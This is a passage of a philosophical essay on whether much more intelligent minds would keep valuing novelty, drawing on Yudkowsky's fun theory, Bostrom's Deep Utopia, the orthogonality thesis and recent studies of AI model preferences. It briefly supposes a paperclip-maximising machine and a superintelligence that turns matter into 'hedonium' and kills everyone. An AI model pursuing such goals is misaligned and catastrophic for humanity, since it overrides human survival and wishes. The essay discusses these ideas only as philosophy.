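Yudkowsky replies that people now value novelty for its own sake, even if evolution gave them boredom because exploring was useful. He compares this to sex, which people enjoy even when they use contraception. A mind that valued novelty only as a means would eventually do without it. He imagines a machine that only wants to make paperclips and has 1,000 days left. It should spend a day on research if that would improve its output by 1%, since it would gain about ten days' production. If the research would improve output by only 0.01%, the machine would lose a day's production to gain a tenth of a day's. As the improvements got smaller, it would stop looking for them and repeat the best method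 it had found.

The two sides disagree about whose judgement counts. Peer approves of his life after the change, but someone deciding today whether to become like him has to use the values she has now. If she loves learning, his satisfaction gives her little reason to join him. Similarly, the future love of orchids of Williams's composer gives her little reason to want that life now. *Fun Theory*, a wiki page about the series, also argues that people can only base a system of values on the one they already have. That is a good reason for someone like Yudkowsky to keep boredom, but it gives Mass_Driver no reason to do so.

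### Counting what a mind can enjoy

Ziesche and Yampolskiy try to make fun space precise. They define a function, fun(mind, information), which is true when both of these conditions hold:

- The mind is able to turn the information into knowledge.
- Either the mind has never done this with that information before (novelty fun), or it enjoys the process anyway (process fun).

A biologist who discovers a new beetle by her usual methods has novelty fun. Leonhard Euler already knew Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, so he may have had process fun when he found a different proof about 2,000 years after Euclid. Someone who looks at a familiar painting in a new mood can also have process fun. Process fun therefore includes some repeatable pleasures that a theory about learning new things leaves out.

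The function can be written as a table, with a row for every possible mind and a column for every possible piece of information. A mind's fun space consists of the entries marked "true" in its row. Although the table has infinitely many columns, a row can have finitely many true entries. For example, a mind that enjoyed only 12-note tunes made from eight pitches would have a finite fun space. Ziesche and Yampolskiy acknowledge that they can't prove fun space is infinite.

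They still expect enhanced minds to have enough novelty fun even if every challenge becomes easy, because new information never runs out and processing it can be fun even when it's routine. But their definition counts all new information as fun if the mind can understand it, including the next number in a telephone directory. This contradicts their remark that many novelties are boring. It would also count Peer's table legs as fun, since no two pieces of wood have exactly the same grain.

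The table also leaves out how one experience affects the next. Someone who has never seen a Rubik's Cube might have a true entry for each of its 4.3 × 10^19 arrangements. After she solves a few dozen cubes, most of the entries for arrangements she has never seen could become false. Her row shows which experiences would be fun next, so counting its true entries would greatly overstate how much fun her life could contain.

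Ziesche and Yampolskiy also mention a possible mind that has fun whatever information it receives. It would have the largest fun space, because every entry in its row would be true. Peer's exoself could add any number of true entries to his row, so counting them is no better a test of a good life than enjoyment alone.

### Insight and everything else

Several readers of *Complex Novelty* think Yudkowsky overvalues insight. One asks whether Yudkowsky would carve even four table legs to have a table, and defends the simple pleasure of making things. Another can't see why solving one more random mathematical problem is better than carving one more table leg.

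Yudkowsky agrees that novelty is only one dimension of fun, and that few people would want to spend eternity studying Turing machines. The *Fun Theory* page lists beauty, pleasure, love, company, learning and challenge among the things a good life needs. This answers the objection that his theory is too narrow, but it also weakens the claim that larger minds have more to enjoy, because his argument for growth concerns learning. In 2002 he wrote that people could eventually exhaust the possible combinations of tastes. A mind that understood far more mathematics wouldn't necessarily have more good meals to enjoy.

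Other readers suspect that Yudkowsky is describing his own tastes. The first commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* says that many people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, as long as they get money and status. Another reader replies that these people's lives probably change more than they seem to, and that they would find a truly static life unbearable. Alicorn objects to any utopia that would enforce one person's idea of fun. She doesn't want to eat insects on an artificial savannah for fifty years while she works out how to fire pottery. Vladimir Nesov replies in the comments that Yudkowsky meant the series to help people notice flaws in imagined utopias, not to give an AI rules to enforce.

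Yudkowsky acknowledges that novelty is a human value. He imagines aliens who happily replay the best level of the best video game forever, and others who get bored so easily that they would look at one day in one human life and skip the rest. If he is right, greater intelligence doesn't by itself make a mind want endless novelty. A human who became more intelligent might keep that desire, but an artificial mind would have it only if it came from its makers or its history.

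### Other people and things at stake

Yudkowsky's 2002 essay requires emotional involvement as well as an endless supply of puzzles, since the puzzles aren't enough if nobody cares about them. He suggests redesigning emotions so that each stage of a hard problem brings its own tension and reward. He concedes that a passion for such problems would be arbitrary, but says the human taste for fat is arbitrary too. His proposal resembles what the exoself does to Peer, except that the redesigned mind would still notice when its problems stopped being new.

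He also gives other people a large role. *31 Laws of Fun* points out that other minds are among the most complicated things anyone deals with, and that sympathy makes dealing with them different from operating a machine. It therefore advises against giving people artificially perfect partners, which would make life simpler. Other people may also keep providing enough novelty for a growing mind if they grow as well.

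A safe world would leave people fewer chances to help one another, because nobody's life would need saving. In the 2002 essay, Yudkowsky suggests that someone could help a loved one conquer a kingdom in a multiplayer game. The help would matter only if the loved one badly wanted the kingdom and couldn't win it alone. He considers letting people keep a little unhappiness so that others can help them, or changing their emotions so that giving someone a great benefit feels as satisfying as preventing a disaster. He is wary of simulations in which someone desperately tries to save a character she knows is a puppet, because he thinks they may be self-delusion.

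*31 Laws of Fun* adds that a life shouldn't be a series of disconnected episodes with no lasting consequences. Peer's life fell short of this standard long before his passion for table legs. None of the other mathematicians in his world will ever know about his theorems, and each new passion replaces the one before.

Other people can also use up the supply of new insights. One reader of *Complex Novelty* imagines a society that can copy insights from one brain to another. An insight would then be a real discovery only if it was new to everyone, and learning a known one slowly would feel like a pretence. Yudkowsky partly agrees, since he warns that an easy way round a challenge makes it feel less real even to people who refuse to take it. Suits's golfer, by contrast, isn't troubled that she could pick up the ball. In 2002 Yudkowsky suggested that people could remove the feeling that only unavoidable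 challenges are real.

A larger mind can make life less enjoyable for smaller ones just by being there. *31 Laws of Fun* gives Banks's Culture as an example of a world in which vastly superior minds overshadow the human characters. Yudkowsky sees two remedies. People could change their emotions so they no longer minded being unnecessary, or the superior minds could stay well away from whatever people were trying to do.

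## Bostrom's solved world: what a much more intelligent mind would still value

The people in Banks's Culture live among machines that do everything important better than they can. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines that this happens to all of humanity and goes as well as it possibly could. People develop superintelligent AI safely and use it wisely, and eventually nobody has to make an effort for any practical purpose. In this solved world, they can also change human nature however they like.

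In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*, Bostrom compares practical necessities to an insect's exoskeleton. Having to pay the rent and brush one's teeth gives a life its shape, much as the shell holds the insect's soft parts together. He asks whether people without necessities would turn into "contented pleasure blobs".

In a review that shares the title of Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom calls the loss of paid work "shallow redundancy". Someone who has lost her job to a machine can still get fit or learn Italian. In "deep redundancy" those efforts become pointless too, because tiny robots could exercise her muscles while she slept and an AI could edit Italian into her brain. Ginevra Davis, in Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, describes Bostrom's example of a parent who insists on bringing up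 a child herself when an AI nanny would do it better. That parent would always be doing the child some harm.

Boredom would no longer be a practical problem, because anyone could switch it off. The remaining question would be whether a life deserves the interest someone takes in it.

### Felt interest and objective interest

Bostrom separates the feeling of interest from objective interestingness. A mind that edits itself can make itself fascinated by anything, as Peer was by table legs. Its life may still be objectively dull, in the sense that nothing in it merits the fascination.

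Bostrom's leading explanation of why people care about interestingness is that seeking new information and challenges helped their ancestors learn. Like Yudkowsky, he thinks a value that starts as a means can come to matter for its own sake.

Bostrom expects objective interestingness to peak around when machine superintelligence arrives, stay very high for perhaps a decade, and then sink far below the level of even the more stagnant periods of human history. He suggests that by then people or machines may have made the most important discoveries, such as that species evolve, which a civilisation can make only once.

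Bostrom's forecast is about the diminishing worth of new ideas, so an endless supply of them wouldn't refute it. People make new ideas by combining old ones, and the number of combinations grows quickly: 100 ideas can form 4,950 pairs, and 1,000 can form 499,500. But the pairs may be worth less and less, like JAPE's riddles. The forecast is closer to John Horgan's view of science than to David Deutsch's, and it has the same weakness as Horgan's, since nobody has a complete list of important discoveries to check it against.

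The length of a life can also affect how interesting it stays. Bostrom jokes that his lectures can't be as interesting to his students as the toy xylophone they got when they turned one. Suppose a small child knows 1,000 things and learns another 1,000 in a year, while an adult who knows 100,000 things learns 2,000. The child has doubled her knowledge and the adult has added only 2%, though the adult learned twice as much. If the adult keeps learning at this rate for 10,000 years and forgets nothing, each further year will add only about 0.01%. Her life gets steadily duller if interest depends on how much she learns relative to what she already knows, but not if it depends on the total she learns each year.

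*New Book Summary*, an anonymous digest of the book, reports that how interesting something is also depends on the scale at which it is judged. One person can add almost nothing interesting to a whole civilisation, but within a family, a birthday dinner can be the most interesting event of the month, even if a billion other families have had one like it. A very intelligent mind might find it harder to keep to the small scale, because it would notice everything the billion dinners have in common.

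Bostrom imagines life after progress has stopped as a living kaleidoscope, with fixed rules at one level and endless new patterns at another. The comparison isn't reassuring, because Schmidhuber's curious learner would enjoy working out how the mirrors produce the patterns and then lose interest in them.

Bostrom is unsure whether people who lived for a billion years would run out of possible art. Scott Alexander's *Book Review*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes Bostrom's suggestion that people who ran short could adjust their standards of interest and learn to appreciate ever finer differences. This could mean discovering real differences, as a wine taster does when she learns to tell two neighbouring vineyards apart, or it could mean making oneself equally thrilled by a second glass of the same wine. Only the taster has found more that merits interest, and even she may find that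 the next difference matters less than the last.

### Other things to live for

The Independent reports that Bostrom sets up "five rings of defence" against futility:

| Defence | What it could include |
|---|---|
| Pleasure | Bliss with no hangover or other aftereffects |
| Rich experience | An enhanced appreciation of natural beauty or quantum physics |
| Activities worth doing for their own sake | Games, art and friendship |
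| Artificial purpose | Climbing Everest although nobody needs to |
| Social and cultural ties | Caring for a loved one, making a gift by hand, keeping up a tradition |

Some of these don't depend on novelty. In a passage that Alexander quotes, Bostrom remarks that the 162,330th cup of tea someone drinks, on her 200th birthday, may be as good as one she drank a century earlier. The number is one more than Peer's total of table legs, presumably on purpose. Drinking tea is the kind of repeatable pleasure that Fischer defends, and it doesn't require great intelligence.

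Purpose is harder to supply. Alexander describes a scheme in which one person arranges to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climber has a real reason to go. He finds this gimmicky and is more sympathetic to duties that nobody can hand over to a machine. For example, if a grandmother wanted her descendants to remember her, a robot couldn't fulfil that wish for them.

He also doubts that sport would survive complete knowledge. If a computer could predict from someone's genes and training exactly how much she would be able to lift in two years' time, a weightlifting contest would go to whoever missed the fewest training sessions, and there would be little to watch. As a remedy, he develops Bostrom's brief mention of zones without utopian technology, which people might enter with their knowledge erased and their intelligence reduced. That would restore the suspense, but only because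 the people competing would no longer have superior minds.

Hammerton's main objection is that Bostrom doesn't explain how to weigh one kind of value against another. Bostrom grants that, on the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a life needs to produce value in the world to be fully meaningful, and nobody in a solved world would have the chance. He replies that such lives would be extraordinarily rich in other ways, and that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough for meaning. But suppose an ordinary life scores 10 for experience and 10 for meaning, and a life in the solved world scores 100 and 0. Adding the scores makes the second life five times as good as the first, while multiplying them makes it worth nothing.

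### Whether Bostrom considers only humans

Davis complains that Bostrom never explores how anything but humans would fare in such a world. She thinks people there would want to change, and that most inhabitants would be new kinds of beings, many of them non-biological. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, is likewise more interested in what far more capable creatures would do than in what someone like himself would do among them. He adds that Bostrom's values are those of a particular time and place. Bostrom says little about honour or having countless descendants, which many past societies would have put first. Hanson recalls that people in the Soviet Union once expected aliens to be communists because they reasoned that aliens would have to be very intelligent.

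The complaint is a little unfair to Bostrom. He discusses people with greatly enhanced minds, and one of the book's stories is about a space heater that inherits a fortune. Its trustees can't benefit something that has no preferences, so they add an AI to it, and it gradually becomes superintelligent. At the end, a character asks whether the trustees should have agreed if the heater had asked at the start to remain a heater.

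But Bostrom mostly asks what people with roughly their current values could still find in such a life. *Book review*, on the blog Bayesian Investor, makes a similar criticism and suggests that someone who lived for millions of years would probably feel differently about needing a purpose. It points out that some Eastern cultures already discourage attachment to purpose, which Bostrom mentions only in passing.

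The philosopher Fin Moorhouse sees a deeper disagreement behind this. In *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, he describes a "humanity forever" view, on which a future without recognisably human values might seem empty, no matter how much its inhabitants had thought about ethics. Others hold that a great future must be radically unlike humanity in its values and perhaps in its inhabitants. They would be content to let a superior mind decide what is worth doing, so it matters whether superior intelligence would lead to any particular values.

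### Whether intelligence determines goals

According to Bostrom's 2012 orthogonality thesis, almost any goal can be combined with any level of intelligence. For example, a programmer who has worked out perfect play at checkers by reasoning back from the end could use the same method to find the best way to lose. The theoretical agent AIXI is a more general example, because it pursues whatever its environment rewards.

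These examples use Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, which makes the thesis easy to accept. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon distinguish this instrumental intelligence from a general intelligence that includes thinking about which goals to have. A mind with general intelligence might wonder whether it should keep making paperclips, but it would still need some standard for answering. If its only standard were the number of paperclips, it would decide to continue.

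A moral realist can reply that some standards are correct regardless of what anyone wants, and that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover them. The discovery would guide the mind's behaviour only if it also motivated the mind. Olle Häggström, in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), calls this combination of assumptions the Moral Realism Tall Order. He remarks that a universe would be beautifully benign if any sufficiently intelligent arrangement of matter in it were bound to strive for the good.

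Even if all great minds converge on the truth about value, they may not converge on creative activity. Häggström discusses a possibility that Bostrom raised in an earlier book, *Superintelligence* (2014). If pleasure is the only good, a mind that discovered this would have reason to turn all available matter into "hedonium", whatever arrangement contains the most pleasure per kilogram and second. Human brains are very far from that arrangement, so the mind would kill everyone. It would also stop making symphonies and invented universes unless they were the most efficient source of pleasure.

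Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill, argues that much of today's moral agreement would break down. People with different values agree on health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost everything. Once everyone has plenty of both, they have to decide what to use them for.

Superintelligent advisers could resolve some disagreements by correcting factual mistakes and faulty reasoning. But people would still start reflecting from different views and might follow different methods. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to two walkers who set off from the same spot. After ten metres they can't be more than 20 metres apart, but after 100 miles they could be 200 miles apart. Self-modification would increase the divergence, because people could turn themselves into very different kinds of mind before they finished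 reflecting.

The comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers together. If there is a moral truth and reflection leads towards it, longer walks would bring them closer. The case for orthogonality doesn't rule out such a truth, and it concerns which minds are possible, not which are likely. An actual superintelligence would have makers and a history, as human minds do, and might inherit a love of creating from them, but its intelligence alone would not justify predicting that love.

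### What would be good for such a mind

What a mind wants may differ from what would make its life go well. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) describe three main accounts of wellbeing. According to hedonism, wellbeing depends only on how conscious experience feels. According to desire theories, a person's life goes well when she gets what she wants. Objective list theories also count goods such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty. Perfectionism, a close relative of objective list theories, holds that the best life develops and uses a person's highest abilities.

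These accounts give similar advice to most people today, because a painter who gets a studio usually enjoys it, wants it and paints better in it. They give very different advice to a mind that can redesign itself:

| Theory | When making worlds is good for the maker | When enjoying them is good for the maker |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | When it leads to pleasure | Always, as far as the enjoyment is pleasant |
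| Desire theory | When the maker wants to make them | When the maker wants to enjoy them |
| Perfectionism | When it uses high abilities | When it takes understanding or taste |

If hedonism is right, even enjoyment has a performance ceiling. Bekenstein's limit on information implies that a kilogram of matter in a fixed space has only finitely many distinguishable states. If the pleasure in each can be measured on one scale, at least one state, or one sequence of states of a given length, has the most pleasure possible. Finding it would be more like solving checkers than like the Infinite Fun, and a mind that had found it could add pleasure only by making more copies.

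Desire theories of welfare have trouble with minds that choose their own desires. If welfare is the proportion of someone's desires that come true, a mind with one easy wish can have a perfect life, and making universes would only put that at risk. If welfare is the number of desires that come true, a mind could raise its welfare by giving itself a billion wishes to count to successive numbers. Most desire theorists would exclude some of these wishes, but they would then need a reason that goes beyond what the mind wants.

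Even in a solved world, some desires can't all be satisfied. Bostrom gives the example of two billionaires who each want the largest yacht. They could keep lengthening their yachts for as long as they had materials, but one of them would always be disappointed. A writer who wants to be the best alive is in the same position, unlike one who wants to write well.

Perfectionism provides the strongest support for the asymmetry claim, because a greater mind has greater abilities to use, and inventing a universe might use more of them than anything else. But it supports working on hard theorems just as strongly. It also gives the most intelligent mind a reason to worry about running out of difficult enough things to do, a worry that a hedonist could ignore.

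Moorhouse and MacAskill use the disagreement to argue that a future could look wonderful and still lose most of its possible value. A galaxy full of "happiness machines" in constant bliss would be close to ideal for a hedonist, but an objective list theorist might find almost nothing of value in it. If diversity matters, a future of identical lives would be a similar failure, even if each life were the best possible one. So a civilisation that values diversity has a reason, beyond each inhabitant's wellbeing, to keep making different worlds.

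### Values that can be full

Some values can be fully satisfied. A woman who promised to scatter her father's ashes at sea, for example, has nothing left to do once she has scattered them. Bostrom suggests that fulfilment may be satiable in a way that interestingness is not. For other values, more is always better, but how much better remains an open question.

*How hard to achieve is eutopia?* distinguishes bounded views, on which there is a limit to how good things can get, from unbounded ones, on which there isn't. Suppose a civilisation can make up to a million invented worlds, and n is the number it makes. Here are three ways to value them:

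- On the bounded view, the total value is 100n/(n + 100), which never reaches 100.
- On the square-root view, it is √n, which grows without limit but more and more slowly.
- On the linear view, it is n, so every world adds as much as the first.

| | Bounded | Square root | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of 100 worlds | 50 | 10 | 100 |
| Value of 900 worlds | 90 | 30 | 900 |
| Value of a million worlds | 99.99 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
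| Worlds needed for half the value of a million | about 100 | 250,000 | 500,000 |
| Worlds needed for 90% of it | about 900 | 810,000 | 900,000 |

The units differ between columns, so the numbers can be compared only within a column. Moorhouse and MacAskill define the numbers through gambles. One future is twice as good as another if a coin toss between the better future and extinction is as good as getting the worse one for certain. Someone with 900 worlds might be able to gamble them for a million, with extinction if she loses. On the bounded view, she should want at least a 90% chance of winning. On the square-root view, 3% is enough, and on the linear view, less than 0.1% is enough.

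On all three views, new worlds can keep adding value forever, so all three are compatible with the literal asymmetry claim. They differ on when to stop if the energy could be used for something else. Suppose each world uses energy that could have produced 0.001 units of value in some other way. On the bounded view, the civilisation should stop after about 3,060 worlds, because the next one would add less value than the energy could produce elsewhere. On the square-root view, it should stop after about 250,000. Only on the linear view should it spend all its energy on making worlds. So even if there is no best possible creation, there can be a point at which it is better to do something else.

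*How hard to achieve is eutopia?* treats views like the square-root one as less plausible than bounded ones. If that is right, anyone defending endless creation has to choose between the bounded and the linear view. The linear view is natural for counting happy people, because each life matters to the person living it, but much less natural for counting works of art, since few people think the millionth sonnet adds as much as the first.

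A future can also fall short in several ways at once. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest treating its value as the product of many factors. If a civilisation gets 80% of the way to the ideal on each of five factors, such as happiness, diversity and the treatment of digital minds, it achieves only about 33% of the ideal value. Making more worlds would add little if their inhabitants were miserable.

### Whether enjoyment needs consciousness

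According to hedonism, a mind with no conscious experience can't have a good life. Some philosophers define enjoyment by its effects. An enjoyable activity holds someone's attention, makes her want to continue and leads her to come back to it. If that is all enjoyment is, a machine could feel it regardless of what it is made of.

This idea is hard to apply to Schmidhuber's lamp-watching learner. Its reward keeps it watching, but hardly anyone would say it enjoys the lamp. Someone who explains enjoyment by its effects can answer that human enjoyment has many more effects, such as those on mood, memory and planning. But then she has to say how many of these effects a machine needs, and an opponent will ask why having any number of them should feel like something.

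In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a society with extremely advanced technology in which nobody was conscious, and compared it to a Disneyland without children. Such a society might keep inventing new worlds forever without anyone enjoying them.

A much more intelligent mind's works could still have value if beauty is valuable even when nobody sees it. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore compared an exceedingly beautiful world with one that was a heap of filth, assuming nobody could ever see either. He thought it better for the beautiful one to exist. Many readers don't share his intuition, and those who do may be imagining themselves looking at the beautiful world. If Moore is right, a ceiling on enjoyment would not put a ceiling on the value of what minds make.

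### Whether a greater mind can enjoy more

Greater intelligence clearly lets a mind understand more things. Alexander imagines minds that appreciate art that is as far beyond people as Shakespeare is beyond a tree frog. But a mind that can understand more things may not enjoy each of them more. Nobody knows whether a mathematician enjoys a proof more than a dog enjoys a walk.

The two abilities could vary separately in a solved world. According to *New Book Summary*, Bostrom uses "autopotency" for the power to change one's own internal states, and people could use it to increase their capacity to find things beautiful. They could presumably do so without getting better at mathematics. A mind could also become far more intelligent while its capacity for pleasure stayed the same or disappeared. If pleasure were all that mattered, extra intelligence would be useful mainly for finding out how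 to increase pleasure.

John Stuart Mill, who had worried in his youth about a shortage of melodies, thought the quality of pleasures mattered as well as their quantity. In *Utilitarianism* (1863), he proposed that one pleasure is more valuable than another if almost everyone who has experienced both decidedly prefers it, and not from a sense of duty. He claimed that such judges prefer pleasures that use their higher faculties, even when these bring more discontent. He wrote that it is better to be "Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied", and that if the fool disagrees, it is because he knows only his own side of the question.

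A much more intelligent mind may not be an ideal judge of whether a string quartet is better than whatever it enjoys now. It could remember being human, but remembering a pleasure isn't the same as still being able to have it. An adult who remembers her toy xylophone would rather read a novel, but she can no longer hear the xylophone as she did at age one, so her preference shows what suits her now. Mill noticed part of this problem when he said that people can lose their capacity for nobler feelings through neglect, but he was less worried about losing the capacity for simple ones.

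Peer is a worse problem for Mill, because he has tried both kinds of pleasure as thoroughly as anyone could and prefers making table legs. Mill could disqualify Peer because Peer's exoself rewrote his tastes. But becoming vastly more intelligent would also rewrite someone's tastes, and Mill's test gives no way to tell whether such a change improves or corrupts a judge.

Minds that could edit themselves might improve on Mill's test. Many of them, starting with different tastes, could switch repeatedly between the simpler and the more complex condition and record which they preferred while in each. If nearly all of them preferred the complex condition even while in the simple one, that would be evidence that it was better. But if each mind preferred whichever condition it was in at the time, the test would not show which was better.

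### What AI models choose

Researchers have begun to test what existing AI models do when they can choose. Anthropic described one such experiment in its May 2025 system card, a report on the abilities and risks of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers connected two copies of Claude and let them talk with almost no instructions except that they were free to do as they liked. In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence. By the thirtieth turn, most had moved on to cosmic unity or other spiritual themes, and some were exchanging emoji or blank messages.

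These models could have discussed any subject in their training data, but they kept returning to the same one. That fits the sameness Jiang and colleagues found in models' metaphors about time. But this convergence isn't good evidence of what the models like, because each copy tends to match the tone of the last message and add a little to it. Two polite and philosophical speakers can drift into rapture this way even if neither prefers it. A better test would be to make the favourite subject harder to reach and check whether the models still went to it.

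*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, measured preferences in a more controlled way. The researchers wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes and repeatedly asked models which of two they preferred. They checked whether a single scale of value could account for the answers. Larger models were more consistent, and less often ranked A above B and B above C but C above A.

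On a desire theory this consistency might matter, because a mind needs fairly stable desires before its life can go well or badly depending on whether they are fulfilled. But the models were only choosing between descriptions, and gave up nothing by choosing. A model trained on human writing could also reproduce the preferences people express without having any of its own, much as an actor can give consistent answers in character.

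Even a choice that requires sacrifice shows at most that a creature wants something. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson studied rats that had lost almost all the dopamine in parts of their brains. The rats made no effort to eat and would have starved beside their food. But when the researchers put sugar in their mouths, the rats still licked their lips as other rats do when something tastes good. They could still like food without wanting it, and people with addictions often report the reverse, craving something they no longer enjoy. Researchers can at least compare rats' faces and brains with those of other mammals. A language model's reports of pleasure are much harder to check, because it has learned from human writing what enjoyment sounds like.
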